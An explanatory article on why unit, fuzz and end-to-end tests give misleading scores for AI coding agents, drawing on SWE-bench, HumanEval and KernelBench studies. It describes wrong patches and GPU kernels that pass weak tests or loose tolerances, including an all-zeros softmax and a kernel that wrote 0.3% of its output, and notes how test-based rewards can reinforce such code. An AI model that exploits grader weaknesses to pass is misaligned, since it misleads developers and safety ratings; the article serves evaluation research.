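# Pitfalls of unit, fuzz and end-to-end testing as grading methods for AI coding agents

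## How do tests turn an agent's code into a score?

An AI coding agent is a large language model that works on software through tools. It reads files, runs commands, edits code and checks the results, continuing until it submits a code change, or patch. Developers compare agents using benchmarks, which are collections of tasks. Each task consists of a specification (everything the agent is told about what the code should do), a code environment to work in, and a set of tests. The tests run on the changed code, and their results determine whether the task counts as solved. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

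Nobody reads the code during grading. This makes it practical to grade thousands of tasks, but it also means a score can be no better than the tests.

### Oracles, references and harnesses

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of research on automated testing, splits a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is right. Its running example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns false for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A test can confirm that result only if somebody has put the answer, or a way to find it, into the oracle. The other three parts are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is difficult because for many programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance.

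The source of the oracle depends largely on the testing method. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, distinguishes three methods for grading code.

Unit testing checks individual functions or classes. A programmer picks an input, works out the right output and writes an assertion, a line of code that raises an error unless the code being tested produces that output. The assertion is the oracle, the part of the test that decides whether the output is correct. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, grades code this way.

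Fuzz testing runs the agent's code on automatically generated inputs and compares each output with that of a reference implementation, a program trusted to be correct. The reference supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to work them out by hand. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, uses this method. Outside benchmarks, fuzz testing often has no reference, and testers look for crashes instead.

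End-to-end testing runs a whole application through a user's workflow, such as logging in and filling in a form. The oracle checks what the user would see or what the application has stored. SWE-Lancer is the usual example among coding benchmarks.

All three methods depend on a reference solution, often called the gold patch, which is the change or program that the benchmark's creators treat as correct. In fuzz testing, this solution is the oracle. In unit and end-to-end testing, it is used to check the task and the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a known working answer that passes every check proves that the task is solvable and that the grader works. It proves nothing about other answers. Mughal and Bilal argue that a verdict deserves no more trust than the source it rests on, so if a reference program has a bug, its wrong output is counted as correct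 for every agent tested.

The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the tests and reads their results. "Harness" can also mean the software that gives a model its tools and lets it act, which causes some confusion. Anthropic calls the grading software the evaluation harness and the software around the model the agent harness. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" mostly for the agent harness.

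### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the public history of 12 Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They started with 93,139 pull requests, which are proposed code changes. They kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after applying each fix. They kept a task only if everything installed and ran, and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

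In each pull request, the changes to test files become the hidden tests, and the other changes become the reference solution. The agent gets only the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task well suited to grading by tests. A user of sympy, a symbolic algebra library, reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The agent receives the report and the sympy code. A hidden test calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that the result equals the expression 2x/(x−1). The test fails before the fix and passes after a correct one, regardless of how the agent wrote it.

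Once the agent has submitted its patch, grading runs as follows:

1. The harness resets the repository to the commit before the fix and installs the project.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the harness tries to repair its formatting and applies it again. A second failure scores zero.
4. It runs the test files and saves the log.
5. A parser specific to that project turns the log into a list of tests, each marked pass or fail.
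6. The harness checks that list against two others, which the authors recorded when they ran the reference solution.

The fail-to-pass list contains tests that fail before the reference solution is applied and pass afterwards, so they check whether the agent fixed the issue. The pass-to-pass list contains tests that pass both before and after, so they check whether the agent broke something else. The agent gets no credit unless every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the log counts as failed.

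The score also depends on the environment, since a missing library can make a test fail even if the patch is correct. Jimenez and colleagues originally built one environment per release version of each project. The maintainers of SWE-bench now build a separate Docker image (a packaged system) for every task, with the repository already installed at the right commit.

Tasks have 120.8 tests on average, but a few tasks with thousands of tests pull that figure up, and most of the tests check old behaviour. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. For a typical task, then, the evidence that the agent solved the problem is a single test, which a developer wrote with a particular fix in mind. Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl object that tests from the original pull request can encode its choices, such as which functions exist and what arguments they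 take, so another sound design may fail them.

### Two kinds of error

A grader can go wrong in two ways.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Code is correct** | Correct acceptance | False negative |
| **Code is wrong** | False positive | Correct rejection |

A false positive is wrong code that the tests accept, and a false negative is correct code that they reject. Readers who come from software testing may know the terms the other way round, because there a "positive" result means finding a bug, whereas in a benchmark it means a successful solution. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), for example, defines a false negative as a failing test mistakenly reported as passed.

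Zhu and colleagues say an evaluation has outcome validity when its result is positive if and only if the task succeeded. This condition rules out both false positives and false negatives. Seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed violated it somewhere.

When a program must pass every test, it is hard for a suite to avoid both false positives (accepting wrong programs) and false negatives (rejecting correct ones). Adding a test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so it can remove false positives but also create false negatives. Deleting a test has the opposite effect. Making a suite larger or more lenient therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate grading. The suite needs tests that fail wrong programs without failing correct ones.

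A good benchmark also needs task validity, which Zhu and colleagues pair with outcome validity. It requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 38% of the airline tasks are intentionally impossible, and the right outcome is to leave the booking records unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. The check on the records works as designed, but passing it doesn't show whether the agent can read a fare rule.

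### A worked example: the median

Suppose that the specification asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle value in sorted order or, when the count is even, the mean of the two middle values. An agent submits a version that sorts the list and returns the element whose position, counting from zero, is half the list's length, rounded down. This is correct for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their mean.

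A unit test calls the function on [3, 1, 2] and asserts that the answer is 2. The wrong version sorts the list to [1, 2, 3], takes the middle element and passes. This is a false positive caused by the choice of input, since the assertion itself is correct.

A fuzz test that generates lists of three random numbers and compares the function with a correct reference also passes the wrong version, however many lists it tries, because no list of three elements can expose the bug. On [1, 2, 3, 4] the reference gives 2.5 and the wrong version gives 3, but this generator never produces lists of even length. If it instead picks a length from 1 to 10 at random and fills the list with numbers that almost never repeat, each list has a one in two chance of exposing the bug, and the chance that ten lists all miss it is one in 1,024. The number of inputs matters much less than whether the generator can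 produce inputs on which right and wrong programs differ.

A test can also produce a false negative by rejecting correct code. Suppose a second agent submits a correct version that always averages two central elements, using the same element twice when the list has odd length. On [3, 1, 2] it computes (2 + 2)/2 and prints "2.0", because division in Python yields a decimal number. A test that compares numbers accepts this, since 2.0 equals 2, but one that compares the printed text with "2" rejects it. The second test is overspecified because it requires a detail that the specification leaves open. The wrong version prints "2" on that input and passes, so the overspecified test not only lowers the correct program's score but ranks the broken program above it.

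An end-to-end test would put the function inside a small web application. A script opens the page in a browser, uploads a file containing the numbers 3, 1 and 2, presses the button and reads the median off the page. This can catch bugs outside the function that the other methods miss, such as the application reading the file's header line as a number or showing the previous user's result. Both of the earlier errors can still occur. Uploading three numbers hides the even-length bug just as a direct call does, and because the script reads the result as text, a mismatch between "2.0" and "2" is more likely. Correct code also fails on any run where the script reads the page before it has updated.

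### What depends on the scores

The most visible use of test-based scores is to rank models, and the gaps between the leaders can be tiny. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists models from three companies within 0.4 percentage points of each other on the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1: GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a gap of 0.4 points is two tasks. Analysts also use such scores in broader comparisons. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on a general capability index (166 to 164) but behind it on an index of software engineering benchmarks (164 to 167).

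Developers also use tests to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. For code, the reward often comes from passing a test suite. An error in the tests then affects the model as well as its reported score. A false positive rewards wrong code, and a false negative teaches the model to avoid a correct solution. Grading and training are closely linked; the SWE-bench team, for instance, followed its benchmark with SWE-smith, a release for people who want to train their own software engineering agents.

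Test scores also inform decisions about safety. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks from its models and deciding which safeguards they need. In 2024 the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously was a key component of the framework's Medium risk level for model autonomy, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to track it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company has since stopped reporting scores on its own screened version of the benchmark because of flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions during training. The post still describes tracking autonomous software engineering capabilities as an important part of the framework. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement and placed the smaller GPT-6.2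 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

For a safety rating, false negatives are worse than false positives. A false negative can hide a dangerous ability until after release, while a false positive makes a model look more capable than it is and may lead the developer to add safeguards it did not need. When OpenAI examined the original SWE-bench in 2024, it found that the benchmark erred toward false negatives and systematically underestimated what models could do.

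## Why does wrong code pass unit tests?

A developer who fixes a bug usually adds a test to the same pull request. That test only has to confirm that the fix works and fail if somebody later undoes it. A benchmark needs the same test to tell every correct patch from every incorrect one, including patches the developer never thought of. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in five accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks screened by human reviewers, is wrong, and attributes this to the mismatch between what the tests were written for and how the benchmark uses them. Tests written for one particular fix can also be too strict, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains in an audit of the newer SWE-Bench Pro, where some tasks also have low-coverage tests.

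Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a fail-to-pass test establishes little, because it only distinguishes the broken program from the one the developer repaired. An agent's patch produces a third program, and the test may not detect what is wrong with it.

Researchers in automated program repair, where software searches for patches, met this problem long before language models wrote patches. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the software is supposed to do. Wu and colleagues describe work by Long and Rinard on two such systems, SPR and Prophet, in which plausible but incorrect patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The ratio may be different for language models, which don't search through edits the way those systems did, but the reason for it still applies. A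 small test suite rules out few programs, and there are many more ways to pass it than to fix the bug. Another study that Wu and colleagues cover found the same problem among novice human programmers.

### An input the test never tries

`PolyFit`, a function in the Python charting library Seaborn, fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The benchmark task seaborn-3010 is to make `PolyFit` handle missing data, but the task's test covers only rows in which both x and y are missing. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a patch from IBM's agent SWE-1.0 passes this test but fails on other incomplete data.

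The right treatment is to drop every row that lacks either value. The IBM patch instead deletes the missing values from the x column, separately deletes them from the y column, and raises an error if the two columns no longer have the same length. On a dataset of five rows, this works out as follows:

| Missing data | x values left | y values left | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 lacks both x and y | 4 | 4 | Fits the curve correctly |
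| Row 3 lacks only x | 4 | 5 | Stops with an error |
| Row 3 lacks only x, row 4 lacks only y | 4 | 4 | Pairs the x of row 4 with the y of row 3 |

The benchmark tests only the first situation. Yu and colleagues added a test for the second, which the reference solution passes and the IBM patch fails. The third follows from the same lines of code and is arguably worse, because the length check passes and the user gets a curve through a point that isn't in the data.

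### Half a fix

A patch can also fix the symptom reported in an issue but omit other necessary changes. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django (django-11276). The issue asks for a different output format from `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to put on a web page. Another function, `urlize()`, reverses the escaping before it processes web addresses, so it must handle the new format too. The reference solution changes both functions. The coding agent Trae changed only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the developer's test checks only the output of `escape()`. Trae's patch failed the paper's generated test, which runs both functions and checks the final address, while the reference solution passed.

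Wrong code can pass unit tests when the tests never run part of what the reference solution changed. Li and colleagues list this among four common weaknesses of the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The others are a narrow choice of inputs, assertions that check too little, and missing context from the environment.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a partial fix to scikit-learn. The library's clustering method OPTICS crashed with a `TypeError` when `min_samples` was set to a fraction between 0 and 1. The agent LearnByInteract repaired only some of the faulty code, so certain fractions caused a `ValueError` instead.

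### Damage outside the issue

The accepted patch for sympy-22714, which Wang and colleagues also examined, stops the crash in the issue but breaks something that used to work. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it creates them, but users can switch this off with `evaluate(False)`. After doing so, the user who reported the issue tried to create a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 and got the incorrect error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted".

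The error comes from a safety check. For each coordinate, SymPy calls `im()` to get the imaginary part and raises the error if Python counts the result as true. Normally `im(1)` returns 0, which counts as false. With evaluation off, it returns an unevaluated expression, which Python counts as true whatever its value. The reference solution raises the error only if SymPy can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. The agent CodeStory instead put the whole check under the condition `if evaluate`, so it no longer runs when evaluation is off.

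Both patches stop the crash and pass the benchmark's tests. They differ on a point that actually has an imaginary coordinate, `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of −1. The reference solution correctly raises the error, while CodeStory's patch creates an invalid point without raising it.

Pass-to-pass tests are meant to catch changes that break existing behavior, but SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In django-13279, CodeStory changed how Django encodes session data in a way that didn't match the existing decoding function. Django's developers already had a test that exposes the mismatch, but it is in a file that the benchmark doesn't run.

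Some patches introduce errors unrelated to the issue. LearnByInteract's patch for django-15104 fixed the bug but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, which created duplicates. A CodeStory patch for SymPy tried to catch an exception type that the code never defined. Python raises an error for an undefined name only when it runs the line that uses it, and no test reached that line.

### A misread log

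Sometimes the tests are good enough but the harness misreads their results. Its log parser matches text patterns, but Django prints some tests over two lines, with the name on the first and a description and the result on the second. UTBoost (Yu et al.) found that the parser had recorded one such test's description, "Regression for #9362", as its name. If two tests share a description, they become a single entry in the results, and a pass for one can overwrite a failure of the other.

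Yu and colleagues rewrote the parser and corrected the lists of expected tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in Verified and 164 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the full benchmark. The corrections exposed 79 wrongly accepted patches in Verified and 64 in Lite.

The older repair systems also had problems with their test harnesses. Wu and colleagues describe a re-examination of archived patches in which one of the programs under repair was the PHP interpreter. In that setup, the output of the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

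### Counting the wrong patches

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) measured how often wrong code passes the unit tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions with an average of 9.6 tests each. One task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order, but it still passed the original tests.

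Liu and colleagues' tool, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT for about 30 inputs per task that are likely to expose bugs, then alters them automatically to produce about 1,000 more. It compares the graded code's output on each input with that of the reference solution. This raised the average to 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many as before. With the added tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%, while two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT overtook it.

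Most of the extra tests were unnecessary, since a selection of about 16 per task lowered the scores almost as much as all 764. The most effective way to choose them was to keep tests that had caught wrong code from other models. A benchmark needs tests much like these, and a pull request doesn't provide them.

Testing whole repositories is harder, because a patch can change several files and there may be no single function to call with test inputs. Early reviewers therefore read the patches, including 251 passing ones from SWE-agent running GPT-4 for the SWE-Bench+ dataset. They judged 31.08% of these suspicious because the tests were too weak to verify them. After they removed the suspicious patches and the tasks that gave the solution away, the agent's score dropped from 12.47% to 3.97%. Wang and colleagues object that this review covered only one agent on the full SWE-bench, which contains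 many low-quality tasks.

The PatchDiff study examined 877 passing patches from three agents on the screened tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first ran all the test files in each project, not just those from the pull request. They excluded flaky tests and failures that concerned only coding conventions. Then they compared each patch with the reference solution using PatchDiff, a tool they had built.

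PatchDiff looks for functions that a patch changed, or that call changed code, and picks up to ten that the developers' tests call directly. It then prompts GPT-4o mini to write tests that pass with one of the two patches and fail with the other. To screen out flaky tests, it runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps only those that always pass with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

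| Agent | Passing patches | Fail the full developer tests | Behave differently from the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

The two checks mostly catch different patches. Of the 260 patches that behaved differently, 215 had passed the full developer tests. On 133 of the patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two ordinary test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none.

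UTBoost also compares patches with the reference solution, but Yu and colleagues applied it to the submissions of more than 40 agents on each of Lite and Verified. GPT-4o wrote new tests, and two of the authors reviewed each disagreement between a patch and the reference. The team found insufficient tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks, which is 36 different tasks because the two sets overlap. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 accepted patches in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified. With the parser corrections, the totals were 176 wrong patches in Lite and 169 in Verified. The parser corrections alone account for 79 of those 169, so almost half of the wrong patches in Verified could be found without new tests.

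Later papers disagree about these counts. Zhu and colleagues cite 7.7% of Lite tasks and 5.2% of Verified tasks, which matches 23 of 300 and 26 of 500. *SWE-ABS* reports that UTBoost strengthened only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks, even though Boxi Yu is the lead author of both it and the UTBoost paper. It claims that its own method strengthens 25.1 times as many, but the factor would be about 9.7 with the original count of 26.

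The number of wrong patches a study finds also depends heavily on its method. The UTBoost and PatchDiff studies both examined OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, which originally scored 53.0%. UTBoost's tests and parser lowered the score to 51.8%, a loss of six tasks. In the PatchDiff study, running all the developers' tests lowered it to 49.2%, a loss of 19. UTBoost can write tests only for tasks that at least one agent has passed, and its low count is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Li and colleagues generated tests that don't depend on agents' patches, and these lowered the scores of the top ten agents on Verified by between 4.2% and 9.0%.

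### Is different behaviour a bug?

PatchDiff's 29.6% figure measures differences from the reference solution, which aren't necessarily mistakes. Issues leave many details open, so the developer who wrote the reference had to make choices that the issue didn't dictate. Wang and colleagues judged 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand, using the issue, the project's code and the test results. They found 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

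Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference solution because it contained changes unrelated to the issue. The other two had failed tests that used invalid inputs, for which the program has no defined behaviour.

Some patches are hard to classify as right or wrong. In matplotlib-25311, a user can't save a figure with Python's pickle format because the figure holds a canvas object that pickle can't store. CodeStory's patch leaves out the canvas when saving and sets it to `None` after loading, which is a common way to handle this. The reference solution makes the canvas available again after loading. The issue doesn't specify whether the user needs the canvas at that point.

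Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. They extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches to all 260, then added 23 that only the developer tests had caught. At that rate, the agents' scores would be a little over six points too high (the paper gives both 6.2 and 6.4). The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%.

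Wu and colleagues use the direct counts but stress that the extrapolation depends on assumptions about the sample. They argue that a difference from the reference should prompt a closer look at the requirements rather than automatic rejection. Their review includes an older study in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 Java patches that people had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those labels were wrong, and the other six flags were false alarms.

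The reference solution can also have a bug. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One solution, meant to validate dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because a condition lacked brackets.

One way around the problem is to have models judge patches without seeing the reference solution or the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does this for passing patches in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, using models from two families. A patch counts as wrong only if a counterexample, a case in which the patch misbehaves, confirms it. People still disagree with some of the results: when two of the authors checked 15 of these supposedly wrong patches without knowing the verdicts, one judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12.

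Because of this objection, 29.6% is not a reliable error rate. The objection is much weaker for the 7.8% of patches that fail the developers' own tests, because the developers had already specified the behaviour they wanted in those tests, and the reference solution preserved it.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and they can judge a patch on its merits even if it solves the problem differently from the original developer's. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the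 projects had merged years earlier and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so even code that a project has already merged often fails a second review. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a perfect score. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, compared with 35 points before it, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

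Maintainers rejected half of the patches that the tests accepted, but not always because the code was wrong. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was too long or ignored the project's conventions). Only the first two reasons make a patch a false positive. SWE-bench measures only whether the issue is resolved, so it is right to accept clumsy code that works.

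Maintainers' mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many tasks that had previously failed, but with poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models. Functional faults need a separate count because a single rejection rate doesn't show these differences.

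METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier comparison of one model on 18 tasks, separated missing functionality from inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other quality problems. A patch counted as complete only if it had none of these faults. In the 2026 study, METR asked maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

The reviews differed from real ones. Maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader, which may have made them less suspicious of functional bugs. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't conclude from the rejections that the models can't produce mergeable code, and it warns that models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 might get different results.

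## What does fuzz testing against a reference implementation miss?

Unit tests often accept wrong code because nobody thought of the input that would expose the mistake. In fuzz testing, a program generates the inputs, but somebody still has to decide which properties of the inputs to vary and how close an output must come to the reference implementation's. Those decisions determine which faults the test can detect. Most of the evidence comes from KernelBench.

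### How KernelBench checks a kernel

A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs in thousands of threads at once, each handling part of the data. The data are stored in tensors, arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. A tensor's shape is its size in each dimension, so a table with four rows and three columns has the shape 4 × 3. A tensor's data type is the format of each number, such as 32-bit floating point (fp32) or the less precise 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16, and its memory layout is the order of the numbers in memory.

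Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2) and 50 whole neural networks (level 3). Each task provides working code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and asks for a faster version that computes the same thing. The PyTorch code is both the specification and the reference solution. Grading works as follows:

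1. The harness fills input tensors of a prescribed shape and data type with random numbers.
2. It runs the PyTorch code on them and keeps the output.
3. It runs the submitted kernel on the same inputs.
4. It compares the two outputs element by element. One difference larger than the tolerance is enough to reject the kernel.
5. It repeats this with new random numbers, for five trials in total. If the kernel passes all five, the harness times it against PyTorch.

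The main score is the share of tasks with a kernel that is both correct and faster than PyTorch. Skipping part of the work is an easy way to make a kernel faster, so an incorrect kernel that passes the tests can also show a very large speedup.

For step 4, KernelBench uses PyTorch's `allclose` function, which accepts two elements x and y if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|

The atol term is a fixed allowance, and the rtol term grows with the size of the number. If both are set to 0.01, outputs near 100 may differ by about 1.01, outputs near 1 by about 0.02, and outputs near zero by about 0.01. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) quotes the current settings as 0.01 for both terms in the 16-bit formats and 0.0001 for both in fp32.

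The check has to allow small differences between a kernel's output and PyTorch's. Computers round floating-point numbers after every step, so adding the same thousand numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and fast kernels rarely add in the same order as PyTorch. The size of these harmless differences depends on the operation. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports that in fp32 the largest error of a correct kernel ranges from about 4 billionths for softmax to about 0.001 for two-dimensional convolution, and that in bf16 the largest error reaches about 0.5 for matrix multiplication. A tolerance that suits one operation can be far too loose for another.

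### Shapes, layouts and types that never change

KernelBench varies only the numbers inside the tensors. Each task has one shape, one data type and one memory layout.

Shape matters because kernels process data in fixed-size blocks. If a row doesn't fill its last block, the kernel has to handle the leftover part separately, and that code is easy to get wrong. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1 by dividing each number's exponential by the total of all the exponentials.

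Suppose the kernel works in blocks of four and the row is [0, 0, 0], so the kernel has to fill the fourth place. The correct filler is minus infinity, because its exponential is 0 and adds nothing to the total. Sarkar's faulty kernel uses 0, whose exponential is 1, so the total is 4 instead of 3 and each output is 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of four numbers needs no filler, so the fault doesn't appear. In Sarkar's tests, the kernel failed 13 of 30 cases with varied shapes and none of 10 cases with regular shapes.

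Sarkar planted this bug and eight others by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes. Sarkar also reports that a fixed-shape check accepts all nine, which is hard to believe for some of them if the check is as strict as KernelBench's. For example, one bug omits a factor of 0.5 from the activation function GELU, which doubles every output (0.84 becomes 1.68). A tolerance of 0.01 would catch that.

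A kernel can also fail because of how a tensor is laid out in memory. The 2 × 3 tensor with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is normally stored as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. When a program transposes it, PyTorch usually leaves the numbers where they are and changes only the rule for finding them. The new rows are (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but a kernel that assumes each row is contiguous in memory will read (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Zhu and colleagues criticise KernelBench for never testing such tensors, or edge cases like empty inputs.

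Testing only one data type also misses faults. The largest number fp16 can hold is 65,504, so a kernel that works in fp32 may overflow in fp16.

Whether these are all false positives depends on the specification. Ouyang and colleagues specified in each task the exact tensors a kernel must handle, because the fastest kernel depends on the size and type of the data. A kernel that works only for those tensors arguably meets the task's requirements. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) says that fixed shapes represent some real uses of kernels but not all.

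### Inputs that don't affect the output

Even on the prescribed tensors, random inputs may not expose a wrong kernel. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If every input is negative, the correct output is all zeros, so a kernel that ignores its input and writes zeros will pass. A kernel that omits ReLU will also pass if every input is positive, because ReLU wouldn't change those numbers.

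*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found the second problem in KernelBench and reports that the official inputs lie between 0 and 1. Tests with these inputs also miss softmax kernels that lack a safeguard against overflow. In fp32, the exponential overflows for inputs above about 88, so a sound kernel first subtracts the largest number in the row from every entry. With inputs below 1, leaving out this step makes no visible difference.

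The sources disagree about which inputs the tests use. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an announcement of an updated version of the benchmark, gives the standard normal distribution as the default. Half of the values in that distribution are negative, so the tests would catch a missing ReLU immediately.

Some tasks have the same answer for all or nearly all test inputs. One task takes the mean of a softmax over n numbers. The softmax outputs sum to 1, so their mean is always 1/n, and a kernel can write that constant without reading its input. Another task computes relu(x − 2), which is zero for every input between 0 and 1. With inputs from a standard normal distribution, only about 2% of the outputs are nonzero.

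When METR used KernelBench to measure how well agents speed up kernels, it removed 45 of the 250 tasks. It filtered out tasks whose outputs were all within 0.01 of zero, hardly changed with the random numbers, or were too uniform within the tensor. The Stanford lab, which puts METR's count at 43, repaired most of the flawed tasks instead. One of them applied a softmax after averaging the data down to a single number, so every output was 1. The lab kept some of the operations METR had objected to because real models use them.

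### A tolerance larger than the answer

One KernelBench task applies softmax to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each. The outputs in a row sum to 1, so they average 1/393,216, or about 2.5 millionths. For inputs between 0 and 1, the exponentials average about 1.72 and can't exceed 2.72, so the largest output is about 1.58 times the average, or 4.02 millionths. Agarwal and colleagues measured the same maximum, which suggests that the version they tested also drew its inputs from this range.

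Suppose a kernel returns zero for every element. Its largest difference from the reference is about 0.000004, and the check allows 0.01, so the kernel passes on all 1.6 billion elements without computing anything. Du and colleagues point out that the tolerance is about four thousand times the average output. Even the stricter fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 is 25 times the largest output, so the kernel would still pass.

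Agarwal and colleagues tried the all-zeros output on 60 level 1 tasks. It passed four of them with the bf16 tolerance and two with the fp32 tolerance. They had looked into this because two wrong softmax kernels had turned up in their own results:

- One kernel applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers. Each chunk summed to 1, so each row summed to 384. The outputs were 384 times too large on average but still only about 0.001, well inside the tolerance. With a measured speedup of 1.74 times, this was the team's best result for two days.
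- The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to run 283 times faster than PyTorch. The team investigated only because no kernel could move the necessary data that fast.

No training against the check had pushed the models towards these kernels. They came from ordinary sampling.

The problem gets worse as rows get longer. Du and colleagues calculated that the largest error softmax can hide is 39% of the output for rows of 64 numbers and about 2,500 times the output for rows of 393,216. The Stanford lab enlarged the tensors in many tasks to make the timings more reliable, which also weakens the correctness check for softmax.

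The relative term can also hide faults when outputs are large. Each element of a matrix product is a sum of products. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a sum of 1,000 products comes to about 250, and with both terms at 0.01 the check allows an error of about 2.5. No single product exceeds 1, so a kernel can leave out the last product in every sum and still pass.

### Why more trials don't help

Running more trials doesn't help if no official input reveals the fault. Lists of three numbers could never expose the bug in the median example, and the all-zeros softmax would likewise pass every trial.

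Ouyang and colleagues compared five trials with 100 on a set of 100 generated kernels and chose five as a good compromise between catching errors and saving time. Of the kernels, 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. Among the rest, 50 passed every trial and 19 failed every trial, so five trials gave the same verdicts as 100.

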